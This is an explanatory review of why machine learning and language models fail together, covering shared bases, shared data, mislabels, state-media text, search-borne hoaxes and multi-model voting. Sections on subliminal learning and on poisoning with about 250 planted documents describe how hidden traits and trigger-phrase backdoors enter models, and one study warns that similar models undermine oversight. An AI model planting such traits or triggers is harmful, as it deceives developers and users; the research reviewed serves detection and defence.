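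In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned eight language models, mostly from different developers, on the same set of financial news sentences and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. Errors were correlated across many of the models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar designs, but the shared fine-tuning data could also explain it.

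The study also compared models built on the same base for different tasks. Image models built on the bases VGG16 and VGG19 made fewer errors than those built on ResNet50 or ResNet101, regardless of the dataset. A base that is good for one task therefore tends to be good for others. But the study correlated average error rates from different datasets, so it does not show that models built on the same base fail on the same inputs.

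The study of 224 programming problems comes closer to a direct test. Voting among three programs produced a smaller share of the expected gain when all three came from one model. But programs from one model share more than a base model, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing only a base.

### Traits that pass from a teacher model to its students

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models that it had trained on output from its R1 model. Some were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and others on Meta's Llama, so all six had the same teacher even though their bases differed.

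Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that when a teacher and student start from the same base model, the student can pick up the teacher's traits even after undesirable content is removed from the teacher's text. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not in the right format and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. After training, this copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although its training data never mentioned owls.

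Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which made it often give malicious answers. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for students of an ordinary teacher.

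Student models generally did not pick up a teacher model's traits when the two were built on different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where traits did pass between the two. According to the researchers, both models started training from the same initial parameters.

A mathematical result in the paper helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the base by a small change in its parameters, which also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same parameters can imitate those numbers by making part of the same change. Cloud and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small training step, imitating the teacher on any material cannot move such a student away from the teacher's change. A student with different parameters would not be expected to make the same change, because its parameters do different things.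 Cohen-style retraining would not remove the trait, because it is in the data that every student receives.

Two developers who start from the same base model and train on one teacher's output could therefore end up with the same unwanted trait, even if they check their data carefully and find nothing objectionable. But the experiments measured preferences and harmful answers, not whether two student models make mistakes on the same inputs.

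The effect is also easy to disrupt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it largely to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those places out of training removed most of the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Using a different base model does not fully protect against this. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way of selecting examples from an existing dataset so that models trained on them acquire a hidden trait, such as a particular preference. No single example reveals the trait, and the same selection worked on models with different designs. Unlike in the owl experiment, the examples were chosen for their hidden effect, so the result is stronger evidence about deliberate attacks than about accidents.

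## Defects that come from shared training data

Two companies with no suppliers in common can still train their models on the same data. Training data defines a model's task much as a specification defines a programmer's, and it can likewise put the same defect into versions whose makers never met. The data might leave out a group of people, carry wrong labels, contain a misleading cue, repeat a false statement or include documents that an attacker planted. Retraining or collecting more data fixes only some of these defects.

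### Errors from the sample and errors from chance

Cohen and colleagues measure joint failure by the "conjunctive error", the event that all k models in a group get the same input wrong.

Imagine a grid for one input, with a column for every possible training sample and a row for every possible set of random choices during training. Each cell records whether the resulting model is right or wrong. Suppose 10% of the cells are wrong. They could be arranged in two extreme ways:

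- **Whole columns are wrong.** One sample in ten is bad for this input, and every model trained on a bad sample fails. Three models trained on one sample all fail 10% of the time, as often as a single model.
- **Whole rows are wrong.** One set of random choices in ten is bad, whatever the sample. Three models trained on one sample, each with new random choices, all fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

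Training again on the same sample changes only the random choices, so it can correct only the errors that come from those choices. When each model is trained on a separate sample with new random choices, all the models are wrong together 0.1% of the time, whether the errors come from the sample or from the random choices. A single model is wrong 10% of the time in either case, so developers cannot tell from its error rate which kind of error they have.

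Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem covers learning methods for which the sample matters little. Let q be the probability that a single model gets the input wrong. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the highest probability that two models with the same random choices but different samples give different answers. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples,

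P(all k models fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For example, if q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, three models trained on the same sample all fail together at most 0.13% of the time, for at least 99% of samples. For the other 1%, all three might fail every time. Training each model on a separate sample would lower the joint failure rate to 0.0125%, with no such exception.

Learning methods this stable also need far more data, by a factor that grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore think separate samples are more practical, unless developers want the stability for another reason.

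### A group missing from the sample

In the earlier hiring example, a group that makes up one in 1,000 examples had a probability of about 0.37 (0.999^1000) of being missing from a sample of 1,000. The resulting error fills a whole column of the grid.

If three models have separate samples of 1,000, the probability that all three samples miss the group is 0.37³, or 0.05. But this arrangement uses three times as much data. A single shared sample of 3,000 also misses the group with probability 0.05, because 0.999^3000 is the same number. The table assumes that a model handles the group correctly if its sample contains at least one member:

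| Three models trained on | All three fail the group | At least two fail the group |
|---|---|---|
| One shared sample of 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| Three separate samples of 1,000 | 5% | 31% |
| One shared sample of 3,000 | 5% | 5% |

The protection against all the models failing on the group comes from the extra data, not from keeping the models apart. Sharing all 3,000 examples is much better for a majority vote, since it gives each model the best chance of seeing the group. It is also better when a model needs more than one example to learn from. If each model needs at least three, models that share all 3,000 examples fail on the group 42% of the time, while three models with separate samples all fail on it 78% of the time.

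Separate samples can still help with other errors. Cohen and colleagues compare one model trained on a fixed amount of data with two models trained on half of it each. Each of the two will usually be less accurate than the single model, but for some learning problems, the guaranteed limit on how often both are wrong is lower than the limit on how often the single model is wrong. The improvement grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the proof assumes that every label is correct. Splitting the data doesn't help with missing groups, because both halves miss a group exactly when the whole dataset does.

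All these figures hold only if the samples come from a population that includes the group. If three companies collect their examples from the same hospital or website, and the group never uses it, no amount of data from that source will help. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models gives "false security" against such errors unless the data streams are independent.

### Wrong labels

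Cohen and colleagues' theory assumes that each input has one fixed, correct answer. They note that random errors in shared labels can make models fail together, and that the theory would have to be extended to cover this.

Suppose a dataset contains only one picture of a rare road sign, and there is a 10% chance that its label is wrong. Three models trained on this dataset will all learn the wrong meaning 10% of the time. If each model is trained on a different picture of the sign, and the labelling mistakes are independent, all three will learn the wrong meaning only 0.1% of the time. Including many pictures of the sign also helps, because a few random labelling mistakes among them do little harm.

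Neither remedy works against an error in the labelling instructions, which is the machine learning equivalent of an error in a specification. If everyone follows instructions to label a temporary speed limit as a permanent one, every picture of that sign will have the wrong label, even in datasets that different people collected and labelled.

Testing can also miss such a defect. Developers count a model's failures by comparing its outputs with reference answers, which often come from the same labelling process as the training data. When they do, models that learned the wrong meaning of the sign will pass, and a model that gets it right will appear to fail. A measured failure correlation can therefore omit a defect that all the versions share.

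### Misleading cues

A dataset can have correct labels and include every group but still lead models to rely on the wrong features. If nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, a model can do well by recognising the water, and it may then fail to recognise a boat on a trailer. Training each model on a separate random sample doesn't help, because nearly all the boats in each sample will be on water. A test set from the same source is unlikely to reveal the problem, since recognising water works there too.

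*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) studied how image models come to rely on the same patterns. The researchers trained 20 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, giving each network a different random selection of 45,000 training images. They identified the main patterns, or features, in each network's internal activity and matched them across networks, which gave 680 distinct features.

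The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features also made more of the same mistakes. For every pair of networks, the number of identical mistakes was at least 35% of the two networks' average number of mistakes. The networks were wrong on about 15% of images, so if their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the figure would have been about 2%.

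Two selections of 45,000 images from a training set of 50,000 have about 90% of their images in common. But Jiang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained on only 10,000 images each, with a typical overlap of 20%. This fits the boat example, in which every model's training data contains the same cue even if no two models see the same photograph. The link between shared features and shared mistakes was even stronger among more than 20 networks of varied design.

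The study didn't distinguish misleading features from useful ones or test whether removing a feature would remove the shared mistakes. Sharing few features also didn't guarantee that two models would make different mistakes, because such pairs varied widely in how many mistakes they had in common.

Li and colleagues trained eight models of the same design to predict house prices in California districts, leaving a different input out of each. Four models that kept the three most useful inputs (longitude, latitude and median income) made strongly correlated errors, although each lacked a different one of the other inputs. A developer could truthfully say that these four models use different inputs, but they would still tend to fail on the same districts because they share the strongest predictors.

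### Separating the data from the model's design

To find out how much of a shared failure comes from the data, researchers need to vary the data and the model's design separately. Li and colleagues varied only the design, training different kinds of models on the same data. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors on the house prices. The correlations were strongest between certain designs, such as random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

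These positive correlations can arise without a defect. If houses in a district are expensive for a reason the data do not record, such as a good school, every model will tend to underestimate their price. Two models that made the best possible use of the recorded inputs would make identical errors, with a correlation of 1. Only new information about the districts would reduce such errors.

Model design made a bigger difference for images. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, made errors that correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models. So sharing training data did not make all the models fail on the same pictures. However, the researchers did not try to make the models accurate, and the weaker ones probably made many mistakes that a well-trained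 model would avoid.

The missing half of the experiment would keep the design and task the same and change the data. Bommasani and colleagues came closest in their credit and census experiments, where they generally found more joint failures when models were trained on data from the same people, with some exceptions.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which prompts defeated the safety training of 150 small language models. The results correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.78 between models pretrained on different data. For these models, chance differences between pretraining runs mattered much more than the choice of dataset. But even the models with different pretraining data had the same design and safety training data,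 so 0.78 is not a good estimate of the correlation between models with nothing in common.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.78 may also be small because the 25 datasets did not differ much. They differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication, but they could still have had a lot of text in common.

### How different web datasets really are

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, and each filters it differently. Suppose two developers each keep a random half of all web pages. A page with no copies elsewhere has a one in four chance of being in both datasets. If a statement appears on 20 different pages, the chance that at least one dataset lacks it is only about two in a million. Separate filtering therefore makes datasets differ in their rare material but hardly at all in what many pages repeat.

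Most developers filter their training data to keep well-written text and remove spam, so their selections probably overlap more than random halves would.

Some sources of training data, such as Wikipedia, are hard for developers to avoid. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could affect up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset. Every developer who trains on Wikipedia shares some of that risk.

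Developers have even less choice of training data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports finding 118 million state media articles, in 114 languages, in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. Two developers building models that write Uyghur will probably both train on many of the same state media articles.

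### False statements repeated across the web

A language model learns to predict text, so a statement repeated on many pages can affect its answers whether or not it is true. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Across six studies, they documented state-coordinated media in open training datasets, ran pretraining experiments and then tested commercial models.

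Two competing companies' models can have the same slant because a government influenced the text that both companies train on. Chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries. The newsletter article *State Media Influences LLM Responses* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models showed government influence.

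However, an answer with a favourable tone is not necessarily false, and an average slant does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question. Given the comparison between languages, a failure correlation measured in English may not hold in Chinese.

Shared data can spread corrections too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

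### False answers from live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a false statement that was never in their training data. Training data and search results can also both contribute to the same error. One way to separate them is to ask the same question with search turned off. If the model still repeats the false statement, search results cannot have caused that answer.

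Two models chosen because their training data is completely different can still fail together if both read the same web page. Retraining them would not help. The remedy is to give them different sources or a better way of judging the sources they find.

The invented disease bixonimania shows how quickly false information can reach several products. Its inventor, Osmanovic Thunström, wrote fake papers about it that mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

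The hoax had begun only shortly before, which suggests that search was a more likely source than training data. According to Futurism, ChatGPT's answers nearly two years later first described the disease as probably made up and then, a few days later, as real. Different search results or randomness in the model's answers could explain such a quick change.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes that the companies made during that year, giving their chatbots web access and having them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that declines to answer cannot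 repeat a false claim, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the models had become worse at recognizing false claims.

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an overall failure rate of more than 28%, or an average of just over three failures per claim. At least four chatbots must therefore have failed on the same claim, but if chatbots failed independently at a 28% rate, four or more would be expected to fail on more than a third of claims. Measuring the dependence would require knowing which chatbots repeated which claims.

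NPR and NewsGuard ran a similar test in July 2026 with better results. They asked six chatbots, all with web access, 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

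The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. The test is therefore better evidence of how the chatbots handled search results than of what they learned in training.

How a product uses those results also matters. Google's AI search summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the failed answers from Anthropic's Claude than in its successful ones. NPR also cites Wack's finding that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. On such topics, several chatbots may well fail together even if each searches the web separately.

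### Planted documents

An attacker can deliberately create a shared defect by putting documents online for developers to collect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a fixed number of planted documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

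Planting 100 documents was not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Filling 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Adding clean data therefore does not dilute this defect, although it does help when a group is missing from the data. Retraining doesn't remove the defect either. Souly and colleagues trained each configuration three times with different random choices, and 250 poisoned documents reliably produced the defect. In the grid described earlier, this error fills a whole column.

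Separate web datasets offer limited protection for the same reason. If two developers each kept a random half of all web pages, an attacker would need only about twice as many documents to affect both. Filters could offer more protection, but only if they detect the planted documents.

As with the PHP flaws, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the defect, because the models behave normally until the phrase appears. In this experiment a voter might detect it, since the two models' random gibberish would rarely match, but it would not if the planted documents had trained both models to give the same plausible wrong answer.

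Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest, so the number 250 may not apply to larger models or more complex behaviours. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. Two companies that collected the same documents could therefore end up with different defects, or only one could end up with a defect, depending on how each trained its model afterwards.

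## Errors shared by language models from different companies

Language models from different companies may make the same mistakes because the companies train on much of the same web text. Buyers usually cannot inspect this training data, so they often treat different company names as evidence that the models differ. GitHub's coding agent, for instance, uses a reviewer from a different AI family.

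### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

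On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one option attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). Eckhardt and Lee made the same kind of argument about difficult inputs. The 60% agreement therefore doesn't show that the models have a common origin, but it is just as harmful to someone who relies on one model to catch the other's mistakes.

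Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models affected their agreement, holding the others constant. On Hugging Face, being from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, being from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 points, and two models of average accuracy from different companies still chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

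The study also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is less reliable because both models are compared with the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating looks like a shared mistake.

To see how such similarity could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of those may have been unsuitable for the job. That share rose only slightly when all the models came from one company, but much more when every employer used the same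 model.

As with the Treck library, products sold under different names may also have more in common than their buyers know. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but similar training data alone could hardly produce such a close match.

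### What a different company adds

Several studies from 2026 compare how strongly failures correlate within and between model families (lines of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen). In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used reasoning problems, and *FORUM* (2026) used a task in which models locate described objects in pictures. Gorbett and colleagues made the same comparison for their probes, which judge whether claims are true.

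| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, reasoning | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *FORUM*, pictures | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Correlations were lower between families than within them in every row, but still far from zero. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. With Chen's figures for mixed questions, both would be wrong on 5.8% of questions if they came from the same family and 5.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

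These averages don't separate the effect of family from that of ability. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a lower mean raw correlation within families (0.48) than between them (0.60) on one class of items, but no detectable difference after controlling for ability and subject.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the effect of pairing models from the same company or from different companies. Two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code checked each agent's work. The first agent always used Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. The second used Mistral Small, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each combination handled 6,000 tasks.

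When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that either one failed. Using a different model for the second agent clearly weakened the association. Choosing that model from another company had no consistent further effect. The published counts give these figures:

| Second agent's model | Its failure rate | φ | φ as a share of its maximum | Share of first agent's failures it avoided |
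|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 0.92 | 96% | 8% |
| Different model, same company | 51% | 0.75 | 94% | 3% |
| Different model, different company | 37% | 0.82 | 84% | 13% |

The second Mistral model would be the best choice by φ alone, but φ cannot exceed 0.79 for that model because it failed much more often than the first agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore preferred the odds ratio, which unequal failure rates do not limit in this way. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has not. The odds ratio was about 780 when both agents used the same model, 130 with the second Mistral model and 110 with Gemma. The difference between the last two was within the margin of error.

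Gemma, the model from a different company, has the better figures in the last two columns of the table, but it was also more reliable than Ministral, so its advantage may have nothing to do with who made it. In two further arrangements of agents, the odds ratio was again lower for the different company, but only one of the differences was statistically significant. Above all, the experiment had only one pair of models of each kind, and other models might have given a different result. The experiment is good evidence that a second copy of the same model adds little, but weak evidence that the company makes no difference.

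Some of the overlap probably arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output. When Grok 4.5, which rarely failed, went first, Mistral Small failed on only 6% of tasks going second, instead of 37%. Inherited mistakes don't explain all of the overlap, however, because two Mistral Small agents that worked on the same tasks without seeing each other's output still both failed on about 84% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

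### Shared errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the models amounted to "a single oracle with noise".

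Some of the questions had been settled as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were almost certain and right. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

Answers that leak into training data may hide shared errors rather than create them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared forecasts for events before and after the models' training data ended. The correlation between Claude and Qwen models' squared errors was 0.32 for the earlier events and 0.53 for the later ones, whose outcomes the models could not have learned in training.

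A bigger problem with Spiro's figures is that every model's error is calculated from the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions turn out yes, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 (0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04)), higher than any of Spiro's three figures. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if those studies calculated errors in the same way.

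Other results in the study are better evidence of a shared weakness. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the combined forecasts of Metaculus users, so the models did badly on questions that people could forecast fairly well.

### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

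Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the probability that each model gives to each answer option:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
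2. Calculate the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1). The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally attractive.
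3. Subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by the most that the difference could be:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

For example, suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and are certain of every answer. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on ten, and they choose the same wrong option on six of those ten, they agree on 76 questions and CAPA is 0.31. CAPA would be 0.42 if all ten wrong answers matched and 0.13 if none did. The failure correlation φ is 0.375 in all three cases, because it depends only on whether each model is right or wrong.

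Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models always choose the same option and are right 70% of the time. If they are certain of every choice, CAPA is 1. If they give each choice a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each, CAPA is 0.26. Part of the trend could therefore come from stronger models being more confident. Confidence probably does not explain all of it, since Goel and colleagues found consistent, though less clear, trends with other measures.

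Kim and colleagues' regression also links accuracy to similarity. It predicts the following rates of agreement, on questions that both models get wrong, for models from different companies. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 45% | 74% |
| One strong and one weak | 37–38% | 58% |
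| Two weak models | 39% | 52% |

On Helm, the difference between two weak models and two strong ones is ten times the effect of coming from the same company.

### Why generated code seems to show the opposite

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. On ordinary tests, the failures of GPT-OSS (the strongest model) and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated of any pair, with a φ of about 0.27. Two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, had a φ of about 0.8.

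One possible explanation is that the studies measure different things. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes two rates. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. In the CAPA example above, at least one model is wrong on 30 questions, both are wrong on ten, and they give the same answer on six of those ten, so the rates are 10 in 30 and 6 in 10. Kim and colleagues' main measure is the second rate. The coding study checks only whether programs fail the same tests, which is closer to the first.

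Stronger models could therefore be wrong together less often, but give the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong. However, Kim and colleagues found similar results when they also counted questions that only one of the models got wrong, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the conflict.

Unequal failure rates are a more likely explanation. Suppose a strong model's program fails one of ten tests, and a weak model's program fails that test and four others. Their φ is only 0.33, even though the weak program fails the only test that the strong program fails. Two weak programs that fail the same five tests have a φ of 1. In the coding study, 80% of GPT-OSS's programs passed every test, compared with 45% of Gemini's, so a low φ between them does not show that GPT-OSS makes unusual mistakes.

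Goel and colleagues compared strong models with equally accurate ones, while the coding study compared them with all the other models, most of which were weaker. Both patterns appear in the Hugging Face column above, where two strong models agree most, but a strong model and a weak one agree slightly less than two weak ones.

The choice of tasks could also matter. The coding study left out problems that most programs got wrong, and these may have included the ones on which strong models fail together. Strong models do sometimes fail together on code. In Chen's programming tests, which included newer models, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of the problems.

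The coding study also included fewer models, twelve compared with 130 in the study by Goel and colleagues. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare equally strong coding models and report φ as a share of its maximum. On the present evidence, unequal failure rates and the choice of which models to pair best explain the conflict.

### What could cause the shared errors

Overlapping web data is an obvious possible cause of these shared errors, but companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers cannot easily vary it. Chang and colleagues varied the data for small models and found little effect, but they studied safety training rather than wrong answers to questions.

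Companies may also train their models on the output of each other's models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this problem, but that does not rule out such training between companies. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), a 2026 study by Kuai and colleagues attributes hidden dependence between model families to shared training data, similar alignment training and training on other models' output.

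Alignment training often relies on human feedback, and companies may make their models more alike by rewarding similar kinds of answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This finding fits that explanation, but the study compared existing models, which may differ in other ways. Spiro also suggests that training on human feedback could make models' forecasts more alike, but did not test this.

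Goel and colleagues also examined whether question difficulty or model architecture could explain the trend. Models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of it. Using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more diverse.

Multiple-choice tests can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, changed the order of the options and found that some errors followed the answer's letter instead of its content. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model out of 24, so it is unlikely to explain similar mistakes among strong models. Tempting wrong options are a more likely cause. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, models that answered wrongly tended to choose the same wrong option, and options that nearly matched the right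 answer had a stronger pull on more capable models.

Wrong reference answers could by themselves make more accurate models appear to share more of their mistakes. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models with a true accuracy of 60% will give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. With a true accuracy of 95%, they will do so on 87%. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent shared mistakes are correct answers that the test marks wrong. Kim and colleagues' regression cannot separate this effect from real shared mistakes.

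*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether wrong reference answers explain the errors that models share on numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models of the same family were not detectably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so wrong answers were not the main cause in this study. They may matter more for strong models, which make fewer real mistakes.

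In June 2026 Chen gave a set of 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of these shared failures may be marking errors, since an earlier version of Chen's grading software misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. There is little direct evidence on models released since then.

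Buyers can look for models that make different errors without knowing why models share errors. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how differently each pair wrote by testing how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together. Pairs that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of questions, though the link was modest. Majority votes among five models chosen for writing differently gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes among other groups of similar ability.

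## Whether agreement between models shows that they are right

People who run several models on the same task often accept an answer when the models agree and check it only when they don't. How likely an agreed answer is to be correct depends on how often all the models are right compared with how often they all give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right on 64% of questions and they give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so about 98% of the answers they agree on are right. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions (φ = 0.5) and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Both are then right on 72% of questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so 91% of agreed answers are right. Agreement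 is still useful, since a single model is right only 80% of the time, but errors are more than four times as common among agreed answers as they would be if the models erred independently.

### The effective number of votes

The formula for the effective number of votes, which treats a correlated panel as a smaller independent one, comes from survey statistics. Write 1 when a model is wrong on a question and 0 when it is right, and suppose these values have the same variance, σ², for every model:

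1. If k models err independently, the average of their values has variance σ²/k.
2. If the correlation between pairs of models averages φ̄, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k.
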